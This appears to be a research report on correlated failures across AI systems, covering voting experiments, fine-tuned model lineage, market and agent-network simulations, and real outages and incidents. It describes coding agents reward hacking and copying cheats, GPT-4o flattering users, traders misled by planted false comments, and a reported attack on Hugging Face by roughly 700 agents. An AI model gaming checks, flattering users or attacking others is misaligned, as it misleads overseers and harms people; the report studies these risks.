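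Voting raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. To separate the value of diversity from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues divided each gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
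|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| All in the same language | 37% | 37% |
| All from the same prompting style | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two different models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing languages or prompting styles also gave 44%, but the improvement over keeping them the same was much smaller. A firm that keeps one base model would therefore gain much less from rewriting the prompt or switching from Python to Rust than from adding a second model.

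Even adding a second model did not always improve the result. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. In a vote among three programs from two models, two programs from the weaker model can outvote the one from the better model. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

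Edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, come closest to testing rare failures. Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that two programs both failed and calculated how many standard deviations this count was above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Most of this rise may be an artefact, because each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and the measure grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. But the gap between same-model and different-model pairs grew from 0.36 to 0.78, which is more than the extra tests explain, so programs from the same model do seem to become particularly alike on difficult inputs.

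Counting shared failures can also miss a shared flaw. For one problem about connections on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of reasoning from totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. This mistake caused failures on different tests because the programs differed in other ways.

These results may not carry over fully to the strongest current models, since most of the twelve models were small or older. The contest problems were also short, though their clear specifications should have made independence easier to achieve.

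### The block of failures that voting leaves behind

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems in place of students. The study used 23 models across five coding tools and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the further tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

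In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 tests. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or the coding tool did not reliably prevent the error.

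Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with at least one failure | 44% | 32% |

Voting eliminated the worst individual program's thousands of errors. But the groups that still failed did so on an average of 416 tests, so almost all of the remaining failures came from the common block of 419. Voting cut the overall average number of failures by two-thirds, but it reduced the chance of having a system with the shared flaw by much less.

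Changing supplier could avoid this flaw, because none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any of the million tests. But all 48 programs had passed the acceptance tests, so a buyer with only those results could not have known which supplier to choose.

### What fine-tuning carries over

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) examined what happens when developers fine-tune one base model for different tasks. They trained each of eight language models to classify the tone of financial news, the tone of finance tweets, the emotion in Twitter messages and the topic of news articles. They also trained each of eight image models on four tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and identifying types of land in satellite photographs.

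The paper measures the correlation between two tasks' average error rates as the base model changes. A high value means a base model that does badly at one task after fine-tuning tends to do badly at the other. Error rates on the image tasks rose and fell together. So did those on the three tasks about tone and emotion, but error rates on the news topics followed them less closely. The paper shows the correlations as shaded grids without printing their values. With eight base models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

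This is evidence that the general quality of a base model survives fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned versions fail together. Two versions can each be wrong 10% of the time and never on the same input. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared errors on the same inputs and found widespread correlations among the eight language models after training them all on the same financial news. Those models had different bases but the same training data, whereas a thousand firms that each adapt one model would share a base but use different training data.

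*ReverseMath* (2026) reversed mathematics problems by making the original answer part of the question, and recorded which problems a model could solve only in their original form. These failures overlapped much more within a model family than between families, which problem difficulty alone would not explain. But members of a family can also share later training and data, so the base model may not be the only cause of the overlap.

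*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined a version of Llama fine-tuned for computer security. The researchers altered parts of the model's computation to locate the mechanism it used to classify inputs, and found that this mechanism came from Llama. Fine-tuning had specialised the mechanism instead of building a new one. It had also introduced weaknesses that Llama did not have on the same inputs. Fine-tuning can therefore make two versions of a model fail differently on some inputs even though both depend on the same inherited mechanism.

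*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that a model's similarity to its ancestor fell gradually with each round of fine-tuning but remained detectable over several generations. It mattered little whether the new data came from the same field or a different one. The method measures similarity in what models have learned, and two models that are similar in this way may not share a particular flaw.

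Deliberate attacks are a more direct reason for concern. *One Leak Away* (2025) cites earlier research on image models in which inputs designed to fool a base model often fooled its fine-tuned versions too. It warns that if language models behave the same way, access to a public base model could help an attacker threaten a family of products built on it, including some not yet released.

### Everyday errors and rare flaws

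Local changes can greatly reduce the measured correlation while still leaving some inputs on which every system fails. Suppose the thousand assistants start as exact copies with the same prompt and no randomness, and all fail on the same 1% of inputs. Each firm then customises its assistant. Nine-tenths of the errors now fall on different inputs for different firms, but one input in a thousand still triggers a flaw in the base model that no firm's changes affect. The event correlation falls from 1 to about 0.1 and the all-fail rate from 1% to 0.1%, the same values as in the common-shock example.

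The experiments make this pattern plausible, but none tests it directly. A direct test would fine-tune many versions of one base model on different data and count how often nearly all of them fail on the same input. Ron and colleagues found a rare block of shared failures, but across different base models. Beaumaster and Schrater used copies of one model, but only three at a time, and the errors they studied were common.

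A direct test would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 300,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering a flaw that one input in 100,000 triggers. Testing a hundred fine-tuned versions on those inputs would require 30 million answers. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software requires.

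## Simulations of markets and agent groups

In a market or a team, each agent's action changes what the others face next. Heavy buying raises the price, and one agent's faulty code becomes another's starting point. Simulations track these effects over time, which static tests of shared errors cannot do because their questions stay the same however the models answer.

A simple case is the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran it with 11 AI agents, who gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat. Coin-flippers would lose an average of 0.25 points a round, because more players lose than win. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40, while 11 copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26. In mixed groups, a single Pro agent did 0.11 points better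 than the Flash-Lite agents, but six Pro agents did 0.33 worse than the other five. Each arrangement had only one to three runs, so the single agent's advantage could be chance, but the six Pro agents did much worse than the other five in both of their runs.

The copies' choices had a correlation ρ of only 0.16, but the variance of the net vote was 2.6 times what independent coin flips would produce. For n agents who favour neither side on average, that ratio is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If the correlation stayed at 0.16, the ratio for a thousand agents would be 161, so a weak tendency to act alike can dominate the behaviour of a large group.

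### The variance floor

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues, applies the same arithmetic to the average action, which matters in a market because the balance of orders moves the price. Suppose that each of n agents takes an action with variance σ², and that every pair of actions has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

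Var(average) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. The variance of the agents' average therefore cannot fall below ρσ², the variance floor, however many agents there are.

Ross and colleagues estimated the floor, meaning the variance that would remain however many models were averaged. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part of the model's action that was proportional to the price gap, and compared the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of just under 0.5. At that correlation, the average of a hundred models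 would have a variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the models were independent.

Pairs with higher average scores on either of two general tests of capability had more similar remainders, and this relationship was statistically significant. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

The evidence about providers is limited. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-provider pairs. The result about capability is stronger, but it also rests on seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent observations. The remainder can also include sensible behaviour, since two good analysts would both respond to a change in volatility.

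The panel compared only different models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared both different models and copies of the same model, using four small open models and questions with one right and one wrong answer. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. Using different models therefore reduced dependence here too.

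Begin and colleagues also built a simulated prediction market, in which copies of one model bet on the answers. As the number of copies rose from 5 to 40, they remained equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.5 independent forecasters. Preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer, contributed to this. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Newer models may behave differently, and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from similar text.

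A variance floor does not by itself determine the far tail. In the markets with ten copies, the number of wrong agents clustered at zero and ten, but their average error rate of 44% and correlation of about 0.70 did not determine how strongly. With those two figures, all ten could be wrong on 10% of questions or on 31%, depending on how the shared failure probability Q varies. The range is much wider for rare failures, as in the four probability models for the thousand assistants, which all have the same variance floor.

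### Trading on accurate and false information

Ross and colleagues next had the models trade a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value rose from $100 to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Each market mixed copies of one model with noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The models received recent prices and an imprecise estimate of the true value. The price moved with the balance of orders.

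When the AI traders had accurate information, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily as copies of a model replaced noise traders. This held for all three models tested. With no noise traders left, the gap was about $1.30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Flash Lite had the smallest gap because it placed the largest orders in response to a given mispricing. Acting alike helped here because all the copies pushed the price in the right direction. The paper adds that AI traders made the worst moments more unstable, but it reports only averages for these runs.

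In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and urging the agent to use a lower figure. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error then reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. With neutral comments, every order pushed the price towards the true value, but with the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

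Much of that error follows from the false comments. A trader who believed them would value a $120 asset at between $84 and $96, even if no other AI were trading. Ross and colleagues gave the same false message to every agent in every round, so the experiment measures the damage from a common shock but not π, the chance of one. The only other traders in the simulation acted at random, so no one could exploit the mistake. In a real market, a trader who saw through the comments could buy the underpriced asset and help correct its price.

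The runs with accurate information used five random seeds per condition, and those with false information used three. Both sets varied the share of AI traders but not the total number of agents, so they did not test whether the variance stops falling as a population grows. Support for that claim comes from the algebra and the panel.

Ross and colleagues also show why mixing models offers limited protection. They divide the variance of an agent's remainder into a part shared by copies of its model, σ_a², a part shared by everyone in the same environment, σ_p², and a part of its own. If a very large number of agents use g models in equal shares, the floor is

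σ_p² + σ_a²/g.

If the three parts make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, the floor is 50% of a single agent's variance with one model and 27.5% with four, and it can never fall below 20%. False information that everyone reads increases σ_p², which adding models cannot reduce. In this simulation, however, σ_p² came mainly from giving all agents the same starting portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Real firms start from different positions.

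*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports mixed evidence on whether AI traders herd, or move together. In experiments at the Federal Reserve, AI agents followed one another less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. None of the surveyed studies recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

### How a market can undo a shared choice

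Ross's simulated market had few ways to correct a shared mistake. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market that had several. Every day for 30 days, each of 50 AI agents had one load to send and ranked its top three of 20 carriers. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with enough room. Carriers raised prices when demand exceeded their capacity and built up customer ratings as they completed deliveries.

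On the first day, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier when given the same set. Over the following days, the three largest carriers' share fell and settled at 42% on a measure that gives recent choices more weight. Random choices would have given 18%.

Limited capacity was the main reason the first-day favourite lost customers. Full carriers turned loads away, and agents began to try other carriers, including some with no ratings. When Ezaki and colleagues cut the speed of price changes to a fifth, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended up with a similar share. In the main runs, this shift raised the average price the agents' firms paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their average gain per load.

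Telling agents how much room each carrier had left prevented most of the crowding. It reduced the final share of the top three carriers from 46% to 29% and doubled the firms' gains. (The 46% comes from ten runs and the 42% above from five.) Dividing the agents among models from the three companies gave a share of 41%, a reduction that could be due to chance. But when agents could see all 20 carriers, Gemini agents ended with 51% of choices on three carriers, while Claude agents stayed at about 30%, close to their level with shorter lists.

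Individual runs differed widely from these averages. The final share was only 31% in some simulated markets but stayed as high as 69% in others. A market that usually disperses demand may therefore sometimes fail to, and those failures matter more than the average to a firm planning for a bad year.

Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day convergence as an upper bound, because all 50 agents had almost the same prompt and differed only in priorities such as cost or reliability. Real firms would give their agents different instructions and contracts. The simulation also measures crowding more than error, since a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether it delivered.

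The damage from a joint failure depends largely on whether a similar correction exists and how quickly it works. In the freight market, the correction took about a week. Crowding corrects itself when agents compete for something scarce, but many shared mistakes involve no such competition. For example, if a defective update makes a thousand assistants approve false refunds, approving one refund does not make the next harder to approve, and the update can do its damage in an hour.

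### Contagion between agents

The traders and shippers made similar choices because they had similar models or information. Contagion can produce a large event without a shared cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the task properly, spread among coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The agents' instructions were not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

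Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later.

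About 21 of the 191 agents that were free to choose in a network cheated (11%), but only six could see the planted cheater's code, so at least 15 must have begun cheating for some other reason. Seeing teammates fail may be one such reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The agents also shared a model and a faulty test, so a common cause and contagion probably both contributed, and the gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the effect of copying.

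Experiments that changed only what an agent could see give stronger evidence that copying matters. Adding a single cheat marked "accepted" to the team's record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent copying. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated.

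Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the networks used the same OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem of the same kind.

Even when m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is below 1, the size of a cascade varies greatly. Suppose that the number each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, and that the network is too large to run out of working systems. The chance that one failure grows to a total of n is then

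e^(−mn) (mn)^(n−1) / n!

| Further failures per failure (m) | Average total | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 in 700 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 57 |

If each failure directly causes m others on average, raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the average total by five and the chance of at least 100 failures by almost a billion. Even at 0.9, 41% of failures cause no others, so a firm could see many incidents end harmlessly before a large one. When m is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the network. If m is 1.5 and failures spread at random, the cascade dies out early in 42% of cases and otherwise reaches about 58% of systems.

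Adding connections can push m above 1 without any change to the model. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) tested small groups of Grok 4.3 agents and found that a third of the agents exposed to an error adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five links. The first agent therefore passed the error to an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 others, respectively. But in the 12 tasks followed to the end, the error spread to an average of only a third of the other agents, even with five links. In so small a group, the first agent has already exposed everyone to the error, and those who resisted it once may keep resisting it.

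Susceptibility also varies between models, and the ranking depends on the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code while GPT-5.5 almost never did, roughly the reverse of Vaid's pattern. The paper also derives a similar threshold. When cheats are still rare, their share of the accepted work shrinks if a propagation factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Agents that can solve the task honestly lower this factor because their solutions make cheats a smaller share of the work other agents see.

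The risk of using one model everywhere therefore depends on how susceptible that model is. Suppose that each failure causes an average of 1.8 others in a network that uses only model A, and that model B is immune. In a random, even mixture of the two, half of all contacts are with model B, so m is 0.9 and cascades die out. In a network that uses only model A, one failure has a 73% chance of starting a cascade that reaches about 73% of the systems. A network that uses only model B is safe, but its owners may not know beforehand that model B is the immune one.

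A warning can lower m with little effort. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that persuade AI agents to pass them on, and found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and they judged the risk to be "real but currently limited". In Vaid's networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But their effect depended on timing and on whether earlier cheating had been approved. In a test with smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that the system had accepted it.

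## Failures seen in deployed systems

In the simulations, researchers supplied the false message or the first cheat themselves. Incidents in deployed systems show what sets off joint failures in practice, how far they spread and how long repairs take. Most well-documented incidents are outages, which are easier to notice than bad decisions.

### A dormant flaw in security software

In the largest incident, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update on 19 July 2024 that disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. It was not an AI failure. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the affected devices at less than 1% of all Windows machines and attributes the wide economic damage to the kind of enterprises that used the software.

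CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the flaw to a software version released that February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule accepted any value in the last field, so the software never read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. Computers that received it tried to read the missing value and crashed. The machines already shared the flaw, but they failed together only when a common trigger reached them.

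CrowdStrike issued the bad file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected, nor were Macs and Linux machines. Recovering took much longer than replacing the file, because many crashed computers could not stay online long enough to download the good file and needed a workaround. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

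Repairing an AI model centrally would avoid that delay. But if a thousand agents had spent those 78 minutes deleting records or sending payments, each firm would still have had to undo its own damage.

### Network and provider outages

Cloudflare's network delivers about 20% of the world's websites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that a Cloudflare failure on 18 November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's video service Sora, and reportedly Claude. The AI models had not failed.

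A change to database permissions triggered the outage (Cloudflare, 2025). It caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated traffic. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software failed. Problems began at 11:20 UTC. After engineers restored an older file, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

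Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this did not contain the fault, because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, whether or not it came from an updated part of the database. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time.

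Customers on the newer version of the routing software saw errors. On the older version, sites stayed up, but the software scored every visitor as a likely bot, so sites with rules against bots turned away real people. Running two versions did not prevent a joint failure, but it changed its form for some customers. A count of websites that went offline would have missed those customers.

A second outage, on 5 December 2025, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Both outages followed configuration changes that spread worldwide almost instantly (InfoQ, 2026).

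A fault can also affect several models from one AI provider. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records errors on both models from 13:58 to 16:22 UTC on 25 February 2026. The notice gives no cause. A firm that used one of these models as a backup for the other would have had an unreliable backup during that period.

### Three providers on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that all three services going down at once is unusual. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

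| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Grok | About the same time | 10:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |

Neither account includes the number of users who lost service. OpenAI and Anthropic reported higher error rates rather than a complete outage, so many requests may still have succeeded.

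A common shock could plausibly explain two of the three outages. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is one of its customers. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX discloses that Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity in its Colossus data centres. Claude and Grok therefore run in some of the same data centres, although they are rival models from different companies. Anthropic did not say, however, that the Memphis outage caused its own.

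Contagion could explain the third outage, ChatGPT's. ITPro reports speculation that users who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error, which can happen without extra traffic, although extra traffic could have exposed it. Such surges can do damage. In Cloudflare's outage, after engineers had fixed the original fault, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for almost an hour.

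Chance could reasonably explain why OpenAI's outage overlapped with the other two, but it is a poor explanation for all three coinciding. Suppose each provider has two three-hour outages a month, at random times and independently of the others. Each is then down 0.8% of the time, and all three will be down at once about once in 200 years. If all outages fall in the busiest quarter of the week, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, a triple outage will happen about once in 13 years. But if one event brought down both Claude and Grok during those busy hours, an independent outage at OpenAI would have about a 6% chance of overlapping with theirs.

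ITPro confirmed that Cloudflare was operating normally and found no reported downtime at Amazon, Microsoft or Google's cloud services. This makes a single cause behind all three outages less likely, but a smaller supplier shared by the affected services could still have failed.

For customers, the outage could last longer than the providers reported. Duke University lost both OpenAI and Claude that morning, and its service log, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), lists the OpenAI problem as resolved at 11:33 Pacific Time, while OpenAI marked its incident as resolved at 9:15. The later errors at OpenAI may account for part of the gap, and the university also monitored the service for an hour and a half before declaring the problem over.

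### An update that changed ChatGPT's behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that changed ChatGPT's responses without interrupting the service. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the update made the model excessively eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

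OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the flattery. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that free users got the old version back before paying customers. It puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million, which indicates the update's potential reach but doesn't measure the harm it caused.

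OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have given the same result, because a model that flatters people can score well on a test of whether it pleases them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the figures were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

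Small trials can also miss an increase in a rare harm. Suppose an update raises the chance of dangerous advice from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 3 in 100,000. A trial of 100,000 conversations would produce three cases on average instead of one, but the old version would produce three or more in about 8% of such trials. If 500 million people then had one conversation each, the update would cause 10,000 additional cases.

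OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If one of the five were withdrawn, the 95% confidence interval for the true withdrawal rate would run from 0.5% to 72%. If most behavioural shocks come from updates, counting updates is still more useful than counting months, because a month without a release provides little evidence that releases are safe.

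In a later case, roughly 700 OpenAI agents acted together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, so the number involved does not show whether they all had the same disposition or the behaviour spread between them.

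### Staged updates, pinned versions and fallbacks

In a staged update, a provider releases a change to a small group first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Pinning a version means staying on it until one chooses to move. A fallback is a second system or a manual procedure that takes over when the first system fails. The entries below are judgements based on each incident's cause.

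| Incident | Staged update | Pinned version | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Would probably have stopped the file after the first crashes | Little help, because the rules came separately from the software | Machines without the software |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Would have helped if it had covered the file as well as the database | No help, because Cloudflare issued the file to everyone | A route that bypassed Cloudflare |
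| Three AI providers | Little help against a data-centre outage | No help | A provider that was still working |
| GPT-4o | Little help with the measurements OpenAI used | Would have kept the old behaviour, where available | Another model, once someone noticed the fault |

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both changed their procedures to release updates in stages. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to successive groups of machines, with a waiting period between them, and gives customers more control over when rules arrive. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if its monitoring detects trouble. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of one of its main systems for different groups of customers and updates the free customers first. It expects a repeat of the November fault would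 now reach only a small percentage of traffic.

How much a staged update reduces the risk depends on how well the checks between stages detect faults. Suppose a provider releases an update to 1% of its customers, then to 10%, then to all of them, and each of the two checks catches 90% of bad updates. If the checks are independent, 1% of bad updates get past both and reach every customer. If both checks measure the same thing and miss the same faults, 10% do. With GPT-4o, a second round of asking users whether they liked the answers would have missed the same faults as the first.

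With staged rollouts, more bad updates will also stop at 1% or 10% of customers, and fewer will reach all of them. A provider's incident count could therefore stay the same while the chance of a near-total failure fell by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Firms that pin a model version switch to the new one on different dates, which spreads the change over time. Pinning can also delay repairs, because a firm that has pinned a flawed version keeps the flaw after others have moved to a repaired one. It stops protecting firms when the provider retires the old version and they must all switch by the same deadline.

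A fallback can be useful even if it sometimes fails at the same time as the main system. On 3 September, Claude had problems for 173 minutes, while OpenAI's first routing error lasted 34. A firm that switched from Claude to OpenAI would have had service for much of the morning, except during that error and the later ones. Grok would have been a worse fallback because its outage covered much of the same period as Claude's. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that firms should use several models and find out which infrastructure their providers depend on.

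Fallbacks can help spread a failure if many firms choose the same one. Suppose provider A handles 40% of all requests and provider B handles 30%. If A fails and half of its requests move to B, B's load rises by two-thirds within minutes. Each firm's fallback may have worked in a test, when no other firm was switching.

### Audits of commercial systems

Unlike an outage, the failure of different companies' systems on the same person may go unnoticed. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an early attempt by Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues to measure such shared failures. They used records of predictions that nine commercial systems made between 2020 and 2022, three each for text, images and speech. The records covered 1.7 million data points.

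In every group, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted, and some people got a wrong result from every available system. As with benchmarks, some of this could come from cases that are hard for any system.

Toups and colleagues found that improvements to one system also tended to help the people failed by every system less than random corrections would have. Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people, and all three fail the same 5%. If one system corrects a fifth of its errors at random, the share failed by all three should drop to 4%. If it corrects only errors on people whom another system already serves well, the share stays at 5%.

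A smaller comparison used 656 images of skin conditions, three models and two dermatologists. The models all succeeded or all failed more often than the baseline predicted on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists' results showed no such difference, which makes it less likely that the images of darker skin were harder for everyone. But two dermatologists are a small comparison group, and all these systems are older than today's leading models.

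### Signs of dependence in people's work

Correlated errors in AI models could spread further if people copy the models' answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strongly correlated forecasting errors in models from three companies. It also looked for copying on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, by following 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

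Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth as news arrived. After adjustment for this, a model forecast 10 percentage points above the human one was associated with an additional rise of 0.23 points in the human forecast (95% interval −0.27 to 0.73), which was not statistically significant.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, so it covers little more than ChatGPT's first months. It used answers from models that came out later. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy a model, because their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model. The result is weak evidence about people with less expertise who consult AI every day.

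In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs set a random seed, a number that makes their random choices repeatable. The choice of number hardly matters, but 42 has long been a favourite because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of programs that set a seed used 42.

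Before ChatGPT's release, the share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. The paper's text reports the later rise as 0.92 points a month, but its regression adds that figure to the earlier trend, so the total was about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, the share would grow from 42% at ChatGPT's release to roughly the level seen in May 2026.

Burtch also compared whole programs and found that their wording became more alike, especially variable names and the commands for loading data and drawing charts. Neither the overall approaches nor the choice of machine-learning algorithms converged significantly over time. Burtch suggests that contestants choose a strategy themselves and leave routine details to the AI assistant, which tends to write them the same way for everyone.

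Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, although this effect was about half the size of the effect on wording. Kaggle rewards contestants for being different, which most employers don't. Similar programs don't necessarily fail together, and a shared seed is normally harmless. But if an assistant routinely suggested a library with a security flaw, the flaw could expose thousands of programs at once, even if their approaches were quite different.

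### The limits of a short record

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is a natural starting point for a record of widely used language models. If nothing since then counts as a catastrophe, the record at the end of November 2026 contains 48 months without one. With a constant monthly probability π, and months that are independent of each other, the chance of such a record is (1 − π)^48. This equals 5% when

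π = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) = 6.05%.

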